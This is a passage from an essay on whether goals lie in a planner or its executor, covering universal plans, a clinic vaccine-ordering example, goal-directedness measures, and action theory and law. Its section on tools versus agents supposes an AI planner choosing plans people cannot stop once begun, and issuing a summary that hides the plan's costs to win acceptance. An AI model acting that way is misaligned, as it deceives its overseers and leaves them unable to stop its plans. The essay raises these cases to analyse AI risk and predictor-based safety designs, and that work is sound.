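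Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the counting argument concerns arbitrary functions, and that useful tasks are not arbitrary. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Chapman then spent one day writing Blockhead, a program that solves a more general version of the fruitcake problem by copying any stack of lettered blocks. The demonstration used 45 blocks, which have 45! (about 10⁵⁶) arrangements, and Blockhead acted correctly in all of them. The circuit that chooses its actions has 152 gates.

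Blockhead copies a stack of blocks using a handful of visual markers, which work like fingers resting on parts of the scene. To find the stack to copy, which is the rightmost one, it puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table, and then moves it up one block and to the right until there are no more stacks. The marker is now on the bottom block of that stack. Blockhead finds another block with the same letter, puts a second marker on it, and moves a third to the top of whatever is piled on it. If the second and third markers are in different places, it puts the top block on the table and checks again. Once the block it needs is clear, it adds that block to the copy and moves the first marker up one block. It never represents which blocks are in the pile, because they will all go on the table, so it doesn't distinguish between most of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

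The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which in Chapman's program read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulator instead of from an image. The markers are also a form of memory, so Blockhead can act differently when the same scene recurs, which a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense cannot do. But apart from reading letters, the operations on the markers are general ones, such as "move up one block". Unlike Nilsson's sensors, they don't indicate which block to move next. Chapman called Blockhead a trivial solution to a trivial problem. Blockhead shows that a huge number of situations does not by itself require a huge plan, but it gives no reason to expect an equally small circuit for chess.

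In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) found a similar saving from variables. A plan can state the rule "if some block *y* is on the block you need, move *y* to the table" once instead of repeating it for every pair of blocks. With *N* blocks there are roughly *N*^*N* states, but universal plans with variables grow only as *N*³. For nine blocks, *N*^*N* is about 387 million and *N*³ is 729.

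Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, found some common ground in a distinction between two kinds of work on reactive plans. Some researchers wanted plans that specified an action in every situation, and others wanted to store the results of earlier planning for only some situations. With the second kind, the agent has to plan or act badly in the other situations.

Ginsberg noticed that the counting argument also applies to planners. A computer running a planner is a collection of gates too, so a small planner cannot produce most universal plans either. He answered that people solve planning problems by figuring out what to do in a world that behaves predictably, and that machines might do the same. A more direct answer is that most universal plans amount to a random action for each situation, and nobody wants one of those. A useful plan follows from a goal and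 a description of what each action does. Both can be short, so the plan can often be described briefly by giving them with an instruction to search. But an executor with only that description may need a very long time to find its next action.

### Fast or small, but not both

In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) proved a theorem about this conflict between size and speed. They describe a situation by a set of facts, each true or false, and an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. They call a universal plan *sound* if every action it produces is possible in the current situation and it signals success exactly when the goal holds. The theorem's form of completeness requires that an executor following the plan reach the goal in finitely many steps whenever the goal is reachable.

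A plan is *small* here if its size, together with the working memory it needs, grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. It is *fast* if the time it takes to produce each action also grows polynomially. It is easy to make a sound and complete universal plan that is either fast or small.

To make a plan fast to execute, a planner can find a shortest plan from every situation in advance and store only the first action of each in a lookup table. The table can be a tree of yes-or-no questions, one for each fact about the situation. With 60 facts, the executor finds its action after 60 questions, but the tree has 2⁶⁰ endpoints, more than a billion billion.

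The small one stores only a planner. At every step, the planner searches for a shortest plan from the current situation, outputs the first action and discards the rest. Its code is the same length for every problem, and with careful design it needs only modest memory, but each search may take exponential time. The plans also have to be the shortest ones, because otherwise the executor may never reach the goal. Suppose the goal is to lock a door, and there is a lamp that has nothing to do with it. A planner that accepts longer plans might find "turn the lamp off, then lock the door" when the lamp is on, and "turn the lamp on, then lock the door" when it is off. Either plan would work if carried out in full, but an executor that takes only the first step each time will switch the lamp on and off forever.

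Jonsson and colleagues prove that no universal plan can be sound, complete, fast and small for all planning problems unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. The hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions into levels of increasing difficulty. The first level, the class NP, contains questions such as "is there an *x* that passes this test?", where the test is quick to run. The second contains questions such as "is there an *x* that passes the test for every *y*?", for example whether there is a set of orders that keeps the clinic in stock whatever the patients do. Each higher level adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". If the hierarchy collapsed, extra switches above some level would make questions no harder in kind. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that it does not collapse.

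The proof turns 3SAT, a famous hard problem, into a planning problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "*u* or *v* or not *w*", each of which requires at least one of its three parts to be true. The problem is to decide whether some way of setting the formula's *n* variables to true or false satisfies every clause. Jonsson and colleagues build one planning domain for each *n*. Some actions set a variable to true or false, and each variable can be set only once. Other actions mark a clause as satisfied if a variable's value satisfies it. The goal is to have every possible clause marked. Clauses that are not in the formula start out marked, so each formula corresponds to a different starting situation, and the goal is reachable exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

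If each of these domains had a small, fast and complete universal plan, that plan could be used to decide whether any 3SAT formula with *n* variables can be satisfied. It would be enough to follow the plan from the starting situation for at most 8*n*³ + 2*n* steps and check whether it reports success. There would then be a small, fast procedure for each size of 3SAT problem, and hence for each size of every problem in NP. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had proved that this would collapse the whole polynomial hierarchy to its second level.

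The theorem holds even if nobody can compute what the procedures are, so it applies to any planner, including one with unlimited intelligence and unlimited time before execution starts. Such a planner could solve every case of 3SAT in advance, but it couldn't fit all the answers into a plan that was both small and fast.

However, the theorem is about planning problems in general, and particular ones can be much easier. If a fast algorithm finds shortest plans for some class of problems, a plan that reruns it at every step is both small and fast to follow. Version C is another exception, because the clinic's problem reduces to a comparison and a subtraction.

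Jonsson and colleagues also tried letting the executor make random choices. For problems in which every action can be undone, they proved that a small, fast plan can choose actions at random. If the goal is reachable, the executor will reach it with any chosen probability below 100% if it continues long enough. Each step is quick to choose, but their general guarantee of a 90% chance allows for more than five billion steps in a problem with only ten facts.

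### A short plan that searches

The same issue came up in September 2021 in an online conversation between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk. Ngo suggested that following rules might be a natural way for minds to operate. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. When people don't trust an official to pursue a goal honestly, they work out what the official should do and write it down as rules. But reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. Yudkowsky said an effective book would need a "physically unmanageable" number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that", whereas a general intelligence can observe its situation and search for an action. Ngo agreed, but said his suggestion was about the high-level goals a mind might have.

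Yudkowsky's remark fits a book that deals with each observation separately. Version C and Blockhead show that some tasks need only a short book, because one rule can cover an enormous number of observations. There is also another way to shorten the book, which is to replace most of its rules with an instruction to search. This is what the small planner in the theorem does, and the clinic could do it too. Version D is a program that looks for the best order every day:

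```
0. read the stock, the doses in transit, the last four weeks' use
   and which of the ten suppliers are open
1. list every schedule of orders for the next 7 days
2. predict the stock on each of the next 14 days under every schedule
3. pick the schedule with the fewest days outside 200 to 400
   (the first on the list if several tie)
4. place today's order from that schedule and discard the rest
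5. wait until tomorrow
6. if "winter is over" is false, go to line 0
7. end
```

If the prediction in line 2 is a fixed formula and line 1 produces the schedules in a fixed order, an interpreter can run version D without any judgement, since there is a rule even for ties. Version D is therefore a fully specified plan, like version C, but it also searches at run time. If an order can be any multiple of 50 doses from 0 to 400, there are nine possible orders for each day, and version D compares 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, schedules every morning. Planning therefore continues throughout the winter, although the programmer finished in the autumn.

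The planner could in principle have done this work beforehand and given the clinic a table. Stock and doses in transit can each take 401 values, use in each of the last four weeks can take 51, and there are 2¹⁰ combinations of open and closed suppliers. The table would need up to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ rows, and the planner would have to compare 4.8 million schedules to fill in each row. Version D compares schedules only for situations that arise, 140 times in a twenty-week winter. A complete table and version D would place the same orders, so nobody could tell from the orders alone which one the clinic was using.

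Which version is better for the clinic depends on whether the clinic's assumptions about use and delivery hold. If they do, version C guarantees the range, whereas version D could still leave the clinic short of vaccine if its formula for predicting use is bad. If they fail, version D is more useful. For example, if a supplier closes in December, version C keeps sending it orders, while version D leaves it out of the next day's schedules. Version D could also take up a neighbouring clinic's free doses, but only if the planner had thought to include that clinic among the ten suppliers.

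A planner can combine the two. Nilsson proposed tables in which the entry for some situations is "plan". The clinic could likewise run version C while its supplier is open and switch to version D when the supplier closes, so it would need no run-time search in most winters. Ginsberg saw such a table as a way of storing plans the agent already has, and thought the harder problem was deciding what to do in a situation for which it has none.

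Version D also makes it less clear that the planner is the source of the choices. The logistics student who wrote version C settled the order for every count and could have recited it. If the same student writes version D, the program again fixes an order for every set of readings, but the student has worked out none of these orders. The student would have to run the program to find out what the clinic will order on 14 January if use doubles and three suppliers close. The program now also contains the range. The number 200, which is not in version C, is part of the test in line 3 of version D that picks one schedule over another. This makes version D a better candidate than version C for something that pursues the clinic's goal, whether or not it counts as an agent.

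## Tests for which part of the system has the goal

Unlike version C, version D includes a line that picks schedules by how well they keep the clinic in stock. Whether such a line gives a program a goal depends on what having a goal requires. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria, and one can apply each separately to the planner, the written plan, the interpreter and the clinic as a whole.

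The best-known criterion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that this helps them predict what it will do (MacDermott, Fox et al., *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, 2024). He called predicting a system by attributing goals to it the *intentional stance*. The alternatives are to predict the system from its physical properties or from how its designer meant it to work.

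An official at the district office who saw only the clinic's orders and stock could use the intentional stance all winter. By assuming that the clinic wants 200 to 400 doses in stock, the official would correctly predict an order whenever stock ran low. The prediction would be just as accurate whether a pharmacist decided each order, an assistant followed version B sensibly, or an interpreter ran version C. The official could therefore attribute the goal to the clinic as a whole, but could not tell which part of the clinic had it.

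Applying the stance to the interpreter alone helps a little. On an ordinary Monday, "it wants the refrigerator stocked" and "it will carry out the next line" both predict that the interpreter will place the same order. When the supplier closes in December, the first description predicts that the interpreter will look for another supplier, but it does not. This suggests that we can locate a goal by disturbing the system and seeing which part responds.

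### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds its definition of an agent on this idea. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions given what it observes) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the ideal size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

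Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If somebody lowers *q* to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

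An ordinary causal graph of this example has three nodes, with arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to its reward. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism node* for each one, representing the rule that determines it. The position's mechanism is the slipperiness *p*, the reward's is the location of the cheese *q*, and the choice's is the mouse's policy. An experimenter alters one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and draws an arrow from it to any mechanism that changes in response. Altering *q* changes the mouse's policy, so an arrow runs from the reward's mechanism to the policy. This is the reverse of the direction between the ordinary nodes, because the mouse acts for the sake of something that comes later.

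The experimenter also cuts some of the ordinary arrows. If the mouse's position no longer affected its reward, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affected anything, it would stop adapting to the location of the cheese too. The second cut matters because many things vary with their surroundings without doing so to bring about a result.

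Whether a simple machine counts as an agent depends on whether one includes the process that created it. If a heater started to cool a room instead of warming it, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its creation process does count as one. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error. Once the policy is frozen after training, the system won't adapt, but training it in a different world would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

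*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines agency through decision problems in which some of the relevant information is hidden. A machine meets the definition if its internal states can be interpreted in terms of such a problem, regardless of how the machine came to exist. Under this definition, whether an interpreter running version C is an agent would depend on the interpreter's own internal states, not on the planner.

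### When orders reduce stock

Suppose a fault at the supplier makes the van take away the number of doses the clinic orders instead of delivering them. An interpreter running version C would carry on as before. If the clinic starts with 400 doses and uses 50 a week, the count falls to 250 on the fourth Monday. The interpreter orders 150, the van takes 150, and by the fifth Monday 50 doses are left. The interpreter then orders 350, and the van takes the last 50. Version C is responsive, since the orders vary with the count, but the rule that links them stays the same, so the written rule and the interpreter both fail the test.

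If the planner had known of the fault, it would have written a different program. The best one available would never order anything, which would at least leave the clinic with 200 doses on the fifth Monday. So the planner passes the test, provided it learns of the fault before writing the program.

Version D passes only if somebody corrects the fixed formula in line 2. It reads the stock every morning, but it uses that formula to predict the effect of an order, and the formula still adds the doses on order to the stock. Until it is corrected, version D will respond to falling stock by ordering more. Once the formula subtracts orders, the same search will choose schedules with no orders.

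Somebody could also correct version C, but it contains no statement about what orders do, so they would have to correct the orders themselves. That would require working out a new rule, which is the planner's job. In version D, they would change one fact and the new orders would follow from it. A program that estimated the formula from the clinic's own records could work without anyone making that change.

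A planner might also have foreseen the fault and added a line to version C that stops all orders if the stock falls by more than 50 doses in a week. The interpreter would then stop ordering soon after orders began to reduce stock. An experimenter who tried only this fault would see a system that seems to adapt, but it would fail with any fault the planner had not foreseen. How well a fully specified plan performs therefore depends on which changes the experimenter tries. A universal plan that covered enough of them would be hard to distinguish from a planner by experiment.

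### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's criterion into a number. They measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The goal takes the form of a utility function *U*, which gives every outcome a score. For a single decision, they assume that an agent pursuing *U* would choose action *d* in situation *s* with probability

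π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d*′ exp(β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the score it can expect from that action, and β stands for how reliably it chooses well. If β is zero, it chooses at random. As β grows, it becomes almost certain to take the best action. The system's *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

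where *n* is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system actually does.

For example, suppose that on a simplified Monday the clinic has either 250 or 400 doses, will use 50 a week, and can order either 150 or none. The outcome scores +1 if the stock stays between 200 and 400 for the next fortnight, and −1 otherwise, so ordering is right at 250 and wrong at 400. If an assistant makes the right choice 80% of the time, the best fit is β = log 2, because the formula then also gives the right choice a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a random guess, so the assistant's MEG is 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues get the same figure for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Tossing a coin would score 0, and an interpreter running version C, which is always right, would score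 the maximum of 0.69.

The interpreter that failed the causal test therefore gets a perfect score. The measure uses only what a system does in its usual circumstances, where version C does exactly what someone who wanted 200 to 400 doses would do. It would also give the same score to version D and to a complete table of version D's orders, although only version D would adapt to a corrected formula. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that running their measure under changed conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones. They also criticise the causal test because its result can depend on how someone draws the graph. For example, the mouse counts as an agent only if its graph includes mechanism nodes.

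They recommend treating MEG as evidence. In one of their experiments, the best possible policy on a small grid scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal, but 16.8 when three squares did. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. If the clinic had accepted anything from 0 to 10,000 doses, a winter without a failure would be almost no evidence that any part of it was pursuing that range. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) offers a related measure, which compares how likely a policy is to arise from a more goal-directed way of generating policies and from a less goal-directed one.

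MEG is awkward to apply to a planner. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero MEG towards anything it can't affect. A planner whose programs were never run would therefore score zero towards the clinic's stock, however carefully it had chosen them, but could score higher once somebody ran one. Measuring the planner's goal-directedness towards its own text instead would tell us little, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score towards its own actions, given a suitable utility function.

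### Where to draw the boundary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every test of agency depends on choices like these. It starts from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. Someone has to decide what counts as meeting each condition, and the paper calls these four decisions a *reference frame*. For instance, one could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as Dennett's criterion of usefulness. Whether a system adapts also depends on what one counts as a change. Version C adapts every Monday if a different order is enough, but never adapts if its rule has to change.

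An example from Kenton and colleagues closely resembles a plan and its execution. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. In a graph with all three variables, their method labels the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is to get a certain kind of thermometer built. The method would treat a program, the clinic's orders and its stock the same way. If the modeller left out the program, the orders would become decisions aimed at the right level of stock.

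The reason for asking often settles the choice of frame, which Abel and colleagues call arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a passenger who wants to know when it will reach the next station needs its speed relative to the track. Someone who wants to know whether the clinic's ordering will adjust if the supplier fails in January should draw the boundary around whatever will be operating in January. If the planner left in the autumn, that includes only version C and its interpreter, even if the planner would have adapted. Someone who wants to know why version C contains the numbers 300 and 400 has to include the planner.

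### Three ways to select a planner's output

Even a planner that passes the causal test may not be trying to affect the clinic. Whether it is depends on how it selects what to write. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* discusses this issue in response to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who had distinguished AI agents from AI tools. An agent calculates the action that would maximise some quantity *P* and then carries it out, while a tool makes the same calculation and summarises it for people.

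Suppose a planner has two programs for the clinic. A thorough program would keep the stock in range in 95% of weeks, but it requires a daily count, and there is only a 50% chance the pharmacist will accept it. A simple program would keep the stock in range in 85% of weeks, and the pharmacist would certainly accept it. If the pharmacist rejects the planner's program, the clinic will carry on as it does now, with the stock in range in 60% of weeks.

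A planner that selects for *success if executed* assumes that the clinic will run whatever it writes, so it chooses the thorough program. A planner that selects for *the effects of issuing the plan* also considers the pharmacist's reaction. It expects success in 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5% of weeks if it issues the thorough program, so it chooses the simple one. But it could do better still by issuing the thorough program with a summary that conceals the daily counts, if this made the pharmacist certain to accept. The first planner gains nothing from a misleading summary, because its calculation doesn't include the chance of acceptance. A system that selects its output for *truth* would choose neither program. If asked, it would say that the thorough program would succeed in 95% of weeks if run, and that the pharmacist has a 50% chance of accepting it.

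Armstrong worries mainly about planners that take people's reactions into account. In *Tools versus agents*, he imagines a plan to kill a list of people one by one. Those carrying it out would become suspicious after the first two deaths and stop, so the plan would fail and a tool AI would not propose it. By the same reasoning, the tool would propose only plans that nobody would stop once they had begun. Ideally these would be plans that nobody wanted to stop, but they could also be plans whose harm became clear too late. Plans that bring people back to the AI for more advice would also tend to work better. Armstrong concludes that "the AI may have no preferences, but its plans will have preferences" about how people use the AI in future.

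One commenter objected that a tool isn't trying to maximise *P*, and only has to report correctly which plans would give the highest *P*. Another replied that if *P* depends on how people respond to seeing the plan, the tool has to consider the consequences of showing it to them. The reply seems right, and it means that "success if executed" needs a careful definition. If a plan counts as executed once people begin it, the planner has a reason to prefer plans that they can't stop. Counting a plan as executed only when every step happens as written removes that reason, but the planner may then list plans that people would be horrified to finish, and somebody has to notice this before starting one.

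The causal test, which cuts off a planner's effects, distinguishes planners that the simpler test treats as the same. Suppose a planner learns that orders now reduce stock and that nobody will run its program. If it selects for the effects of issuing the plan, it has no reason to change the program, since no program will affect anything. If it assumes the program will be run, it will change the program anyway. On a strict reading of the test, this second planner was never choosing for the sake of the clinic's actual stock, only for the sake of the stock in its own predictions. The logistics student is a planner of the second kind, because coursework has to be correct whether or not a clinic uses it. A pharmacist writing the same program for the clinic would stop working on it after hearing that nobody would run it.

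### An AI that only predicts

Some researchers want to build powerful AI that selects its output only for truth. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their proposed system Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. In their view, dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness. They intend Scientist AI to have very little ability to act and no goals. They define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A program that sorts pictures into two classes has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it does if its makers give one class double weight.

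A predictor might still acquire a preference during training. If its makers kept the versions whose predictions led to good results, they would be selecting for the effects of issuing predictions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rule this out by requiring training to be *consequence-invariant*, so that what happens after people read a prediction never counts for or against the predictor. They also define the property for the predictor itself. Let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability it gives to *y* when told *x*, and let σ be any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

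*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every such σ. For example, swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet must make no difference to its answers.

They also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the data about equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. They do not prove that these two numbers are small. They offer plausibility arguments instead, chiefly that causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and that nothing in training rewards such coordination.

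The guarantee covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. The 2026 design puts any agency the system needs into a separate program, or scaffold, that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one way this might work, in which the scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch. The predictor then estimates the action's likely consequences, and the action goes ahead only if they stay within safety limits that people set beforehand.

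Some people have argued that an oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, is either useless because nobody acts on its answers or, if people do act on them, as much an agent as any other system. The usual reply is that people fear powerful agents because their outputs are selected to bring about an outcome even if others try to prevent it. Such an agent would give different advice if it expected people to do the opposite of what it said. A predictor's accurate answer stays the same however people plan to use it, except when a prediction makes itself true. If people use the answer differently, they get a different outcome.

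The reply is convincing about the predictor but less reassuring about how people use it. They may ask which code would make a robot achieve something and then load that code straight into the robot. Likewise, a true answer to "Which program is most likely to keep the clinic between 200 and 400 doses?" is a plan selected because it would probably succeed if executed. The predictor found that plan by searching, using a goal that came from the question.

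### Goal-directedness is not a fixed quantity

The tests give no reason to think that the planner and executor divide a fixed amount of goal-directedness, so that the planner must have whatever the executor lacks. Asking whether all of it belongs to the planner assumes that they do. If the clinic's pharmacist writes version D, both the pharmacist and the program can adapt when orders start to reduce stock, and the pharmacist still cares as much about the patients as before.

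Neither part may have a goal. Suppose someone fills in six lines at random, with ten candidate instructions for each, and happens to produce version C, a one-in-a-million chance. Nobody chose the program for its results, and the interpreter won't adapt, so there is no agent by the causal test, even when the test includes the program's creation. The clinic still stays in stock, and its MEG is as high as if an expert had written the program. If the person had instead generated programs until one worked in a simulation and kept that one, the process as a whole would be goal-directed, although each program would still be generated at random.

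Sometimes only the whole system has the goal. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design for systems that learn from rewards, in which a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic adapts to make its predictions accurate, and the actor adapts to follow the critic. Neither has the goal of getting a high reward, but together they pursue it, and a less detailed graph of the same system shows a single agent with that goal. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. A predictor and a short scaffold that always takes the most promising action would work similarly. The scaffold would contain the goal but could not adapt without the predictor's forecasts, and the predictor would have no preference about what happened.

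An assistant who has fewer choices need not lose a goal. If the plan settles the size of an order, the assistant doesn't, so every detail the planner adds to version B leaves the assistant with less to decide. Discretion is therefore closer to a fixed quantity than goals are, which may be why the assumption is tempting. But an assistant who follows version C exactly may care about the patients as much as before, and may telephone the planner in December to say that the supplier has closed.

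## Who counts as the actor in philosophy and law

Knowing which part of a system has the goal does not settle who produced the result. If the clinic still has vaccine in February, somebody kept it supplied, and somebody may be responsible if the program ruins the stock. That might be the person who wrote the program or the person who started it, even if neither has thought about it since.

### A machine that looks up its replies

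The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that holds a conversation without thinking. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. It repeats this after each of the person's remarks, using only the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. In another version, the programmers write a tree with one reply to each thing the person might say. The tree is a fully specified plan that the machine carries out.

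Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet he thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster and credits its programmers with whatever intelligence it shows. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it in. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The chess is brilliant, but the person relaying the moves contributes nothing to it.

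Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even though people designed it, just as children do even if their parents worked hard to produce it. His machine is different because its programmers had already thought of every reply. Version D falls between these two cases. The student who wrote it never worked out the order for 14 January, but the program only compares millions of schedules by one simple test. Block thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing but admits that he can't say what this consists of, so his argument doesn't settle whether version D has intelligence of its own.

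Another objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller, but it still has 10⁷⁵⁰ endpoints if the person speaks first and takes half the turns. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is enough for his purpose, but a machine that nobody could build is a poor model of plans that people can actually write. Version C uses the rule "400 - x" instead of a list, so the student probably never thought about a count of 263, but the rule still sets the order for that count at 137 doses.

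Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, suggested adding the condition that an intelligent system must keep its search from growing exponentially. Block replies that this concedes his main point, that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Ben-Yami disputes that point in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. He and Block agree that the machine is unintelligent but disagree about how one can tell.

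Block's verdict doesn't imply that the planner is the real actor, although it sounds as if it does. He notes that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would be just as simple, and there would then be no programmers to credit. So an executor's lack of intelligence doesn't show that somebody else performed the action. The same inference fails for the version C that someone filled in at random.

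Block also distinguishes his machine from a two-way radio. The person at the other end of a radio hears the question and answers it, whereas the programmers never learn what anyone typed. For this reason, he says the machine would still be doing the responding even if the programmers kept adding to the tapes during the conversation. He thinks the intelligence can nevertheless belong to the programmers.

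Suppose Jones wrote a cruel reply to a remark that hardly anyone would make, and thirty years later a visitor makes the remark and gets the reply. The cruelty is Jones's, but it seems odd to say that Jones, who may be dead, insulted the visitor that afternoon. But people can insult someone by letter, or kill someone with a trap, without being there. Deciding whether Jones did something similar requires a theory of action, which Block doesn't offer.

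### One act under many descriptions

Donald Davidson proposed such a theory in his essay "Agency" (1971). In one of his examples, a man moves his finger and so flicks a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and alerts a prowler. Davidson sees only one action, the movement of the finger, which has several true descriptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description". The man meant to move his finger, so alerting the prowler was also something he did, even if he didn't know anyone was outside. On the alternative view, the man performs several actions, and the movement of his finger generates the others.

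The philosopher Joel Feinberg had named this stretching of descriptions the *accordion effect*. If Peter opens a door and Paul gets a fright, one can say that Peter caused Paul's fright by opening the door, or simply that Peter startled Paul. Davidson took the effect to be a mark of agency. If someone hits a ball through a window with a bat, the batter, not the bat, broke the window. People also say that the ball broke it, but Davidson reads this as shorthand for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. "The program ordered 150 doses" can be true in the same way without making the program an agent.

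The account also allows for long delays. Davidson imagines a queen who kills the king with poison. Once she has moved her hand to pour it, she has nothing more to do, although the king is still alive. Similarly, someone who writes a program that starts by itself has nothing more to do after typing the last line. If the program orders 150 doses in January, the programmer ordered them by typing the program the previous autumn. Writing a plan can therefore be the same act as doing what the plan brings about.

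But suppose the program doesn't start by itself. The student posts it online, and the clinic's manager finds it and decides to run it. The student still typed on purpose, and the typing still helped cause the order. Yet "the student ordered 150 doses for the clinic" now sounds false. Davidson's condition doesn't explain why, since it requires only that the student did something intentional that had this effect. *Rational agency*, which develops a rival theory, rejects his account of action sentences as incompatible with our concepts of responsibility and of attributing actions to people.

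In ordinary speech, the accordion can stretch through other people's decisions as well as through mechanisms. People say that a general bombed a town, though the pilots knew what they were doing, and that a director built a factory without laying a brick. Such descriptions seem most natural when the first person had authority over the others. If the manager tells an assistant to run the program, it is natural to say that the manager ordered the vaccine, but the student has no such authority over the manager. Usage also depends on which verbs a language has, a weakness in Feinberg's version that Michael Bratman called language relativity.

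The accordion effect doesn't pick out a single actor. The student, the manager and whoever built the scanner each did something intentional without which the order would not have gone out. Davidson's theory explains how the student could be an agent of what the program brings about, but a court that has to convict one person and acquit another needs a more selective test.

### Poison on the mantelpiece

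Criminal lawyers distinguish the *principal offender*, who commits the crime, from an *accessory*, who helps or encourages the principal. Under the doctrine of *innocent agency*, someone who commits a crime through an unknowing person, a small child or a thing is the principal, even if someone else physically carried it out.

A leading English case is *R v Michael* (1840). Catherine Michael wanted to kill her nine-month-old son George. She gave his nurse, Sarah Stephens, about an ounce of laudanum, a poisonous solution of opium, and told her to give him a teaspoonful every night as medicine. Stephens thought he didn't need it. According to Legum's summary, *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, she left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave some to George, who died. Michael argued that the other child had caused the death, but the court held that she had. Another summary,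 LexPlug's *People v. Acosta* (the heading belongs to a different case), states the rule that someone who starts a chain of events with the intent to cause death is guilty of murder if an innocent or unconscious agent ultimately causes it, so the law treats the agent's act as the defendant's own.

Michael's instructions specified the substance, the dose and the time of day. If Stephens had followed them, the case would look like a human version of a planner and an interpreter. But Stephens ignored them, and the child who gave George the laudanum had no instructions. The death was still Michael's act in law, because she intended it and neither Stephens nor the child knew what was in the bottle.

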